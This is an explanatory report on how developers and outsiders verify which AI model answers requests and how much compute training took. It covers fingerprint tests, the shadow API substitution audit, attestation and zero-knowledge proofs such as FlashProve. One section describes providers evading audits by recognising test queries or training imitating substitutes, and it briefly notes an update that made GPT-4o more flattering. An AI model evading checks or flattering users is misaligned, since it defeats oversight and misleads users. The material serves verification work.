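# How AI Developers and Third Parties Verify Model Identities and Training-Compute Claims

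## What is claimed about a model, and who checks it?

Verifying an AI model means having someone other than the developer check what the developer says about it: which model answers a request, whether that model is the one that passed a safety test, whether the developer built it from someone else's model, and how much computation its training took. Most commercial developers keep their models on their own machines and sell access over the internet, so outsiders see little beyond the models' replies and the developers' announcements. The methods for checking these claims come from cryptography, chip design, statistics and auditing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers hosted by the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes many of the technical methods as not yet ready to deploy at scale.

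### Weights and names

A large language model is, physically, a set of files full of numbers called weights. There are billions of them or more, and together with a fairly short program they determine how the model turns an input into an output. To set the weights during training, a computer repeatedly runs text through the program, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions slightly. Inference is using the finished weights to produce a reply.

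Customers of a commercial model usually don't have access to its weights. They use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request contains some text and the name of a model, and the reply contains more text and usually the same name. Whoever runs the server chooses the name in the reply, and nothing in the reply links that name to a particular set of weights.

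A developer may change what it serves under a model name for ordinary reasons. It may update the weights and keep the name, or lower the numerical precision, for example by storing 0.73614 as 0.74, which makes the model cheaper to run and changes some of its answers. It may also put different instructions before the customer's text or send easy requests to a smaller model. Model identity therefore covers the exact weights, the numerical precision and the serving configuration that a model name stands for. Model substitution means serving a different model under that name, for some or all requests. It need not involve bad faith. An engineer may regard rounding the weights as routine maintenance, while an evaluator who tested the unrounded version would want to test again.

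### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 10²⁷ FLOP with running a standard laptop for 30 million years. According to leaked data cited in the same article, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days.

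Governments use training-compute figures to decide which models their rules cover. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which include models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the US AI Diffusion Framework set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

A figure in FLOP means little without a rule for what to count. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training (the long first stage, on a large body of text) made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate artificial training data, to train models to reason, and for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Existing rules often leave these out, so two honest developers could report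 very different totals for the same work.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a small change to the file gives a completely different one. Under SHA-256, a widely used function, the hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash except by guessing.

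That makes a hash useful as a commitment, a short published value that fixes a set of weights or records without revealing them. Suppose a developer hashes its weights in January and publishes the result. In June it gives an auditor a file that it says contains the January weights. The auditor hashes the file and compares the result with the published hash, which would differ if even one weight had changed. If the contents are short or guessable, an outsider could hash every word in a dictionary until one matched 2cf24dba, so the committing party attaches a long random number before hashing and keeps it secret until the reveal.

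A digital signature links a message to the developer who signed it. The developer keeps a private key, publishes a matching public key, and signs the message with the private key. Anyone who has the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, applies this to models. The producer hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. A user who downloads the model recomputes the hashes and compares each one with the manifest.

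The guide distinguishes claims about integrity (the model has this hash), provenance (it came out of this process with these inputs) and properties such as a test score. Each claim is qualified by the phrase "as attested by identity A". If A signs a statement that its model scored 90% on a test, the signature is valid even if the true score was 40%. The signature shows who signed the statement and that it hasn't been changed since. The guide's remedy for a false claim is for users to trust that signer less from then on, which helps only after someone discovers that the claim was false. API customers cannot perform even the integrity check, because they have no model file to hash.

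### The roles in an attestation

An attestation is a signed statement about what software, model or workload ran, which a verifier can check. The usual vocabulary for it comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. Applied to a developer that serves a model, its main terms are these:

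- The **attester** is the machine that produces evidence about itself, for instance hashes of the software and weights it has loaded.
- The **verifier** examines that evidence and issues a result.
- A **reference value** is what the verifier compares the evidence with. Here it could be the hash of the weights that an evaluator tested.
- The **relying party** acts on the result, as a hospital might when it decides whether to send patient records to the server.
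- A **trust anchor** is a key or authority that the verifier or relying party accepts without further proof, often the key of the company that made the chip.

The prover is the company responsible for the machine, which makes the claim and supplies the evidence. One organisation can fill several roles at once, but a developer that verifies its own servers and publishes the result gives others little more than its own word to rely on.

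Evidence can reach a verifier in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a result back and shows that result to any relying party. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. A developer with secrets in its evidence will prefer the passport model when the relying party is a competitor, because the competitor then sees only the result.

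The chain of proof has to end somewhere. The verifier accepts the machine's signature because the manufacturer vouches for the machine, and it accepts the manufacturer's assurance because someone put the manufacturer's key in its list of trust anchors. RFC 9334 distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice someone makes about that system. Attestation provides evidence of trustworthiness. The section on hardware discusses how much weight to give a chip maker's assurance.

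### Four claims

What developers say about their models comes down, for the purposes of checking, to four statements about a model M:

1. This reply came from M.
2. The M that customers use is the M that evaluators tested.
3. M does not derive from another developer's model.
4. Training M took C operations.

Proving one claim about a model seldom proves another. A developer could prove that a reply came from weights with a certain hash without showing that any evaluator had ever seen those weights. Similarly, showing that the tested and deployed models match doesn't establish where the weights came from.

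**The origin of a reply** matters first to customers, who choose and pay for a model by name. Developers also have a reason to want the origin to be provable, since an employee or intruder could tamper with the deployed model. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", which would tie outputs to a specific set of weights. It also reports that proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods.

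**Whether the deployed model is the one that was tested** matters to evaluators and to the regulators and users who rely on their reports. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) describe the simplest failure, in which an auditor correctly certifies one model but the provider deploys another and users cannot tell. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that governments evaluating one another's models run both the test and the deployment inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor, to show that the code and weights match. They doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They also note that the science of evaluation is young, so even a test of the right model may reveal little.

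**Derivation** is disputed mainly between competitors. A developer may start from weights it has stolen or has no licence to use, or it may train on replies collected in bulk from a rival's model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for measures against unauthorised distillation of frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Customers have a smaller stake. When a model turns out to be biased, a record of its ancestry helps auditors find the data or training step responsible. This is the only one of the four statements that denies something, and a developer can show what it put into a model more easily than it can show that it disclosed everything.

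Regulators care about **training compute** because the amount can determine whether a law applies. It also matters to states that might one day agree to cap it. Nobody can check the figure by repeating the training, which is expensive and, as Aguirre and Millet note, can yield different weights even with the same code and data. They also note that competition gives developers incentives to under-report how much training a model took.

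On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* that he also said laboratories generally keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers but cannot see their data. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the figure as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Both were interpreting the company's own wording and had no measurement to check it against.

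Work on verifying the four statements is at different stages. *AViD Workshop 2026* treats proof of which model version is running as the natural testing ground for the field, and lists evidence about how much compute training used as a direction for future research.

### Developers A and B

Two rival developers, A and B, each with a model near the frontier, might agree to serve only models that an outside evaluator has tested and to report the training compute of every model they release. Both would be better off if both complied. But neither would trust the other to comply, with some reason, because small breaches would benefit the developer and be hard to detect. For example, A could improve its model the week after the test and skip the retest, and B could leave the compute used to generate synthetic data out of its total.

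Suppose A gives B all the assurance that signatures can provide. The evaluator tests a file with hash *h* and signs a report saying so. A signs two statements, "our servers run the model with hash *h*" and "training took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP". B checks all three signatures, and they are valid. B now knows that the evaluator claims to have tested the file and that A cannot later deny making its two statements. But B still does not know which model A's servers are running, and the compute figure could be wrong by a factor of ten.

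Real developers have partly adopted this arrangement. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of the board. It creates no new regulatory requirements. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported that President Trump told reporters the companies are "really going to be policing each other". The companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord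 on Thursday*. An auditor of A's controls can tell B that A has sound procedures, but sound procedures do not establish whether a given reply came from the tested weights.

Outside review also has a drawback, since developers may redact the evidence that others need to check it. In the autumn Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to sensitive internal data for a review of how fast its research is moving. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish as saying that the company "redacted a lot", which he accepted makes METR's work harder for others to check. The reasons given were commercial sensitivity and the risk of handing competitors a roadmap. In the example, B may not be satisfied by the redacted report even if A's evaluator saw enough to be satisfied.

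A and B could each demand stronger evidence, but each would like to receive it before giving any. Birkholz and colleagues describe a version of this problem between machines. Evidence may be sensitive, so an attester may want the verifier to prove itself first, and one side typically has to start with evidence that is safe to show to a party it does not trust. Between companies, this can cause a long delay, which a later section covers. Meanwhile, B can open an ordinary customer account with A, send requests and study the replies without anyone's consent.

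## Can outputs alone show which model is answering?

As a customer, B can compare replies from A's service with replies it knows came from the right model. Researchers call this black-box testing because the tester sees only inputs and outputs. The test costs little to run, but it gives statistical evidence. That evidence can be strong when a reseller has swapped in a very different model, but it is much weaker when the change is small or affects only some requests, or when the provider expects the test.

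### How a comparison works

A language model rarely gives the same reply every time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the server usually draws one at random. A single reply therefore reveals little about which model wrote it. What distinguishes models is how often each one gives each answer, so a test compares many replies:

1. The tester collects a reference sample, which is a set of replies to fixed prompts from an endpoint it trusts. (An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a model.)
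2. It sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the suspect endpoint.
3. It calculates a number for how far apart the two sets of replies are.
4. It raises an alarm if that number passes a threshold chosen in advance.

The threshold sets the false-alarm rate, the share of honest endpoints that fail. To get a rate of 5%, the tester can compare the trusted endpoint with itself many times and pick the distance that 95% of those comparisons stay under. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms, but more substituted models pass the test.

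The weak point of comparing outputs is the reference sample. Anyone with enough hardware can collect one from a model whose weights are published, but only the developer can supply one for a closed model. A customer can still compare a reseller's service with the developer's own API, and an evaluator can compare the developer's service in June with replies collected from it in January. But if the developer was already serving the wrong model in January, the two samples will match and the developer will pass.

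### How many queries a test needs

Suppose that the true model answers "7" to some prompt 60% of the time and a substitute does so 45% of the time. The tester will accept 5% false alarms and 5% misses. The usual formula gives the number of queries:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.60 × 0.40) + 1.645 × √(0.45 × 0.55)) ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)]² ≈ 117

The figure 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve. In 117 replies, the true model gives about 70 sevens and the substitute about 53, so the tester raises an alarm at 61 sevens or fewer. This assumes the tester knows the true model's 60% rate exactly. A tester who has to estimate that rate from a sample of the same size needs about twice as many replies from each endpoint.

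If the provider diverts only a tenth of requests to the substitute, the share of sevens is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 45% = 58.5%. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 1.5, and because the formula squares the gap, the test needs about 11,600 queries. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) proves that when a fraction ε of requests goes to a sufficiently similar model, the number of queries needed grows as 1/ε², and no test of the replies can avoid this.

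They also identify a case that needs far fewer queries, in which the substitute often gives answers that the true model almost never gives. A single such answer is enough to reveal the substitution, so the number of queries grows only as 1/ε. The right-hand column below shows the case where half of the substitute's answers are of this kind.

| Share of requests diverted | Queries if "7" falls from 60% to 45% | Queries if half the substitute's answers are giveaways |
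|---|---|---|
| All | 117 | 6 |
| 30% | about 1,300 | 20 |
| 10% | about 11,600 | 60 |

With the 60 replies in the last row, false alarms stay below 5% only if the true model gives a giveaway answer less than once in 1,200 replies. Establishing that the rate is this low takes a large reference sample.

Real pairs of models fall between the two columns. Zhang and colleagues built IRIS, a system that prompts endpoints for random digits and strings. Before it queries a suspect endpoint, it calculates how many queries it will need. They tested it on 17 models available through OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to many providers. When 30% of requests were diverted to another model, IRIS detected it 85% of the time with 80 queries, with 1.7% false alarms. The 85% is an average over 218 of the 272 possible pairings. In the other 54, the models were too alike for the test,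 and many were close relatives, such as two Qwen models. A provider that wants a cheap stand-in may well choose a smaller model from the same family.

### What to compare

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a two-sample test, the standard statistical method for asking whether two sets of data come from the same source. They asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages and collected about ten continuations of each snippet from each endpoint. They scored the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions where both have the same token, so "the bank was founded" and "the bank was sold" would score about three. The distance between endpoints is then:

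average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the suspect sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

The test measures the difference between two sets of outputs, which is close to zero if one model wrote both. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught a typical altered model 77.4% of the time. The alterations included watermarking and quantisation (rounding the model's weights). The test was much less likely to detect the mildest rounding, from 32 bits per weight to 16. In a harder version of the test, it caught every swap between unrelated models and about three quarters of some swaps within Meta's Llama family.

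"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar each. Eleven endpoints produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released, while chance alone would explain one or two. Some of the eleven were further from Meta's weights than a completely different model would have been, though the test could not show why.

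Later work used much shorter replies. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) relies on the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all thirty times, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often, and GPT-4o varied among 42, 37 and 57. In July 2026 he asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages. The roughly 326,000 replies cost him under $35.

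Bruckner measured error at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. With all 40 combinations of question and language, both rates were 7.3%. With eight combinations, or about 120 replies, they were 10.6%, and with one combination, they were 23.3%. These figures come from comparing two halves of a sample collected over the same period through the same mix of providers, which is about the easiest condition for recognizing a genuine endpoint. When the reference came from a different provider, the chance that a genuine endpoint scored closer to it than an impostor did fell from 97% to 88%. Bruckner also excluded models whose hidden reasoning cannot be switched off, including some flagship models.

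Active fingerprinting uses prompts chosen to draw different replies from different models. The best-known tool, LLMmap, sends eight such prompts and compares the replies with a library of known models. It names the closest match, which is more useful to a customer than learning only that the model is not the one expected. But that match may be wrong if the library lacks the right model.

### The audit of shadow APIs

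In March 2026, researchers used LLMmap to test shadow APIs, where substitution seemed likely. These unofficial services resell access to commercial models, often in countries where the developer does not sell. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 shadow APIs used in 187 research papers. They then tested eight models on each of three popular services. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) failed the fingerprint check, and another three (12.50%) matched the right model but at an unusually large distance.

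On one service, the endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers then ran both models on two standard tests:

| Test | GPT-4o-mini (official) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science, multiple choice) | 44.61% | 42.93% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 14.44% | 3.33% |

A customer who checked the service with GPQA would have seen almost nothing wrong, but on AIME the substitute solved about one problem in thirty, while the real model solved about four in thirty. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor identity check unless the tester happens to choose a test on which the two models differ.

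The reverse also happened, with accuracy falling sharply while the fingerprint changed little. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API but about 37% through each of the three services. LLMmap still identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three, and the distance was normal on two of them.

To test the reliability of these results, the team built six endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving substitutes. LLMmap raised false alarms 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. Model Equality Testing raised false alarms 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of substitutions. At those rates, perhaps one of the eleven failures would be a false alarm. The identities of the substituted models are less certain. In four of the eleven cases, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one on sale, such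 as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to substitute. The audit covered three services chosen partly for their popularity, so its failure rate does not generalize to all shadow APIs, let alone to developers' own APIs.

### Coding agents

Much commercial use of AI now goes through coding agents. An agent combines a model with a program called a harness, which lets the model read files, edit code and run tests. The harness also adds its own instructions and feedback, which disturb fingerprints based on text. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to tell 24 models apart through three harnesses. The fingerprinting method LLMmap named the right model only 45 to 57% of the time.

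Their own method, LIDAR, looks at how the agent works. It sets three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

- The agent fixes a bug, either with or without an instruction to run the tests afterwards.
- It fixes a bug after a first test run that either goes normally or stops with a temporary error.
- It follows a written specification, and the existing tests either agree with it or contradict it.

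The tester runs the harness on its own computer, so a remote provider cannot alter the record of the runs. LIDAR converts the six runs into 272 measurements, such as whether the agent checked its last edit or retried a failed command without looking into the cause. It then finds the closest match among reference runs from the same harness.

When the model was one of the 24 in its library, LIDAR identified it correctly 91.39% to 98.89% of the time, depending on the harness. In a more realistic trial, Wang and colleagues left some models out of the library and let LIDAR answer "unknown". It then mistook the omitted models for ones in the library in 11.67% to 15% of their runs. It correctly accepted only 71% to 76% of runs by models that were in the library, so an honest endpoint would fail about a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues have not tested LIDAR on services that switch models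 partway through a task, or on a model trained to imitate the way another model works.

### Names without a fixed meaning

The tests described so far are based on the assumption that a model name refers to one particular configuration, and that a dishonest provider serves a different one. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) question this assumption in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. They call a name referentially stable over a period or across a group of users if everyone who uses it reaches the same configuration, including safety filters. A safety finding about a named model applies to later users only while the name remains stable.

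As a partial check, OpenAI includes a field called system_fingerprint in some replies, which its documentation describes as identifying the configuration that handled the request. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values for six model names, always with the same prompt, settings and account. They found between 37 and 223 different values per name. Even gpt-4o-2024-05-13, whose date suggests a frozen version, had 37, and its most common value appeared in only 18.8% of replies.

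This does not mean that OpenAI served 37 different models, because a new value could reflect new server software with the same weights. OpenAI has never published exactly what the field covers, and now marks it as deprecated. The result does show that an ordinary, honest service rotates through many configurations under one name, and that customers cannot tell which changes matter. In April 2025, for example, an update made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so a researcher who had tested GPT-4o the week before could not tell whether the results still held.

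A and B therefore need to define "the model the evaluator tested" before anyone can test for it, by agreeing which changes require a new evaluation. If any change counts, A will be in breach almost continuously, but if only new weights count, A could change the safety filters and still comply.

### What a failed test proves

A failed test shows that the suspect endpoint's replies probably differ from the reference in whatever the test measured, but not why. Honest providers of the same published weights often differ because they use different precision or software. Bruckner found that 10 of 34 such pairs of providers were further apart than some pairs of different models. IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. A more sensitive test will catch more substitutions but also flag more providers who have done nothing their customers would object to.

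Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if substitution is rare. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 endpoints, of which 50 serve the wrong model, and the test has Bruckner's error rate of 7.3% for both false positives and false negatives. It will flag about 46 of the 50, but also about 69 of the 950 that serve the right model, so only about 40% of the flagged endpoints will be serving the wrong one. Repeating the test reduces chance errors, but an endpoint that serves the right model with unusual software will keep failing.

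Identifying which model has replaced the advertised one takes more evidence than detecting a difference between them. In the shadow API audit, Zhang and colleagues refer to substitution only where a fingerprint matches a specific other model. They say that even such a match supports the conclusion but doesn't prove it or show what the operator intended. Two models can also resemble each other because one was derived from the other, and a later section covers the separate tests this requires.

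*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) tries to identify models that developers release under code names, and allows "cannot attribute" as a verdict. It relies partly on the token counts that providers report for billing, because different model families split text into tokens differently. For the same prompt, the count for Ox Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter in August 2026, was consistently 75 tokens higher than the count for GLM-5.3, as it would be if Ox Alpha split text the same way and added a hidden instruction of fixed length. Three unrelated models also showed nearly constant differences on short prompts, but not on longer ones. Xi's analysis of 23 August pointed to the GLM-5.3 line, and the developer confirmed it three days later. This is one success, and the evidence that the analysis came before the confirmation is a dated log that Xi kept. Xi recommends that auditors publish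 a hash of their prediction beforehand, the commitment described in the previous section.

A pass means only that the test found no difference in that sample, on those prompts, at that time. With the 117 queries in the example above, a provider that diverted a tenth of its requests to another model would usually pass.

### Providers that expect the test

All the error rates so far come from providers that were not trying to beat the particular test. A provider that recognises an audit could use the genuine model for the audit and the cheaper one for everyone else. It could also train the cheaper model to imitate the expected answers. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that such imitation can fool fingerprint checks.

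Testers respond by making their queries look ordinary. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a method that compares an API with an authentic copy of the model on the tester's own machine and avoids recognisable query patterns. Bruckner's questions can be reworded without limit, though he has not yet tested whether the fingerprint survives rewording. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping two sets of prompts, a public one that lets others repeat the check and a private one that changes over time. If a service looks stable on the public set but different on the private one, the provider may have adapted to the test. They acknowledge that a determined provider could still evade these measures.

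An auditor can do better with some help from the developer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the short summaries of reasoning some services show beside their answers. Before launch, the auditor secretly assigns each model its own set of words, about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. Later, the auditor counts how many of the named model's assigned words appear in a published summary and checks whether the count is as high as expected for that model. This check requires no access to the developer's servers, but the developer must have agreed to run the add-on.

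In trials on four small open models, this method caught 97.5 to 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject, with a 1% false alarm rate. It also flagged 8-bit versions of the three larger models more than 90% of the time, but flagged those of the smallest model 4 to 45% of the time. Rewriting the summaries across two languages cut average detection to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute trained on genuine summaries passed as the real model 63% of the time.

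A more basic gap, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the check covers the summary but not the answer. If separate systems produce the two, A could have the tested model write the summary while a cheaper model writes the answer that B's customers rely on. To show that particular weights produced the answer, A would have to supply evidence about the computation, using methods such as the recomputation checks and FlashProve described in the next section.

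## Can a developer prove which model produced a reply?

A developer has two ways to give another party evidence about the computation behind a reply. It can record some of the numbers its model computed and let someone who has the weights repeat the computation, or it can attach a cryptographic proof that anyone can check without the weights. Repeating the computation takes little computing power, but a developer will not give its weights to a rival. A cryptographic proof can keep the weights secret, but producing one takes dozens of times as much computing power as running the model.

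### Why the same model gives different numbers

Recomputation is complicated because running the same weights on the same prompt often gives different results on GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most large models). Models usually compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and the rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, so adding 0.4 twice still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

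A GPU splits each long sum into parts and adds them in an order that depends on its software and on how many requests it is handling together. The order affects how the result is rounded. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on one of the proof systems described below, explains how this can change a model's text. Suppose a model scores "sofa" at 7.3102 and "couch" at 7.3101. A tiny rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and because each token depends on the ones before it, every later token may change too. A verifier who required identical text would therefore reject replies from honest servers.

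### Recomputing with a tolerance

A better check compares the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes text, and accepts small differences. Storing one layer's activations for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct takes 262 KB. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses this to 258 bytes using a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar results for similar inputs. SHA-256 would be useless here because a rounding error in a single activation would change the whole hash.

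The check has three steps:

1. While serving a reply, the prover stores the compressed activations.
2. The verifier runs its own copy of the model on the prompt and the finished reply.
3. It compares its activations with the stored ones and rejects the reply if they differ by more than rounding can explain.

The verifier works faster than the original server because it already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel, while the server had to produce them one at a time. Ong and colleagues tested changes to the model, the prompt and the numerical precision, and the method detected every change, with no false alarms. It also worked across different types of GPU.

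*DiFR* (2025) takes a similar approach but compresses the activations with projections, which combine many numbers into a few. According to the research programme MATS, it detects rounding to 4 bits from two output tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered output looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one. The black-box tests in the previous section needed dozens or hundreds of replies because a token carries far less information than the thousands of activations behind it.

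These checks also demand much more of the verifier. The verifier needs the weights, the full text the model received and the random seed the server used to choose tokens (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). Customers of a closed model never have all of these. Recomputation therefore suits open models on rented hardware, or an auditor working inside A's premises. A could also use it on its own servers to detect tampering by an employee.

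*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the work by checking only parts of a run. The prover arranges the numbers from the run in a Merkle tree by hashing each number, then hashing the hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the prover to every number in the tree. To reveal one number out of a million, the prover sends it with about 20 hashes, and the verifier can recompute the root from them.

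The verifier then picks random paths through the computation, and the prover reveals the numbers along them. For models including Llama-2-7B, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The faster check is less certain, because a prover who falsified only a few numbers would probably go undetected.

### How to prove a computation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that the prover did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs, which here are the weights. For a language model, the procedure is roughly this:

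1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It converts the model to integer arithmetic, so that every step has exactly one right answer.
3. It runs the model and keeps the numbers that each layer produces.
4. For each layer, it proves that the outputs follow from the inputs and the committed weights.
5. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

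The conversion to integers is necessary because these proofs check exact equations, which don't allow for rounding differences. Integers add up to the same total in any order. Where a model uses a curved function, the integer version can look up the answer in a fixed table, and the prover shows that each answer it used is in the table.

Most of the remaining work is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). An old trick known as Freivalds' algorithm shows how a verifier can check a product without recomputing it. Suppose the prover claims that X × Y = Z, where X has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), Y has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and Z has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and does three small multiplications:

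- Y × (3, 5) = (45, 61)
- X × (45, 61) = (167, 379)
- Z × (3, 5) = (167, 379)

The last two results agree. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50 in Z, the final number would have been 384. Multiplying two matrices with 5,000 rows and columns takes 125 billion multiplications by the standard method, while this check takes 75 million. If the verifier draws the random numbers from a large enough range, a prover who can't predict them has almost no chance of passing off a wrong product.

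Sable uses sumcheck, a related but more elaborate technique, and combines it with commitments so that the verifier never needs the matrices. The prover usually generates the random numbers itself by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it cannot choose them freely and the verifier does not have to take part.

Until recently, proving which model produced a reply took too long for real services. *DiFR* cites zkLLM, a system from 2024 that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply one token at a time would take more than 18 days.

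### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype of provable inference that it had earlier committed to building. Its Frontier Red Team developed the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such proofs could also help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements".

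The team tested FlashProve on a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, a design that splits parts of the model into many alternative blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. About 16 billion weights take part in any one token, so the prover has far less arithmetic to cover than the model's size suggests. Help Net Security gives these measurements:

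| | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once per model |
| Requests that one commitment covers | about 16 million |
| Size of the commitment | 6.5 MB |
| Proving speed on one Nvidia H100 GPU | about 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
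| GPU time compared with running the model | about 72 times overall, 94 times at the heaviest load |

At 110 tokens per second, proving a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds of GPU time. But Solberg notes that FlashProve reaches this speed by proving requests in batches of 24, so a customer would wait nearly four minutes for the batch to finish.

The baseline in the last row is vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, running on eight H100s. Ticong specifies in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this baseline covers prompt processing. Reading a prompt takes less GPU time per token than writing a reply, so for a service that writes long replies, the proofs would add a smaller multiple of the total GPU time.

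A commitment lasts for a limited number of requests because each batch of proofs uses up some of its capacity to hide the weights. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches of 24 requests, or about 16.5 million requests. One GPU would need almost five years to reach that limit, but a popular service with many GPUs would have to renew its commitment much more often.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the token that follows the text in the window. A customer who received a 300-token reply with such a proof would have no evidence about the other 299 tokens. FlashProve can also check every token of a reply under a looser rule. Ticong reports that this made no measurable difference to speed, which makes sense because a pass through the model already computes a prediction at every position.

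The developers used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, to establish that honest proofs pass, false ones almost never do, and the proofs do not reveal the model's weights. These results apply to the protocol and to a slow verifier that the team also wrote in Lean. They do not cover the fast C++ verifier, although it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

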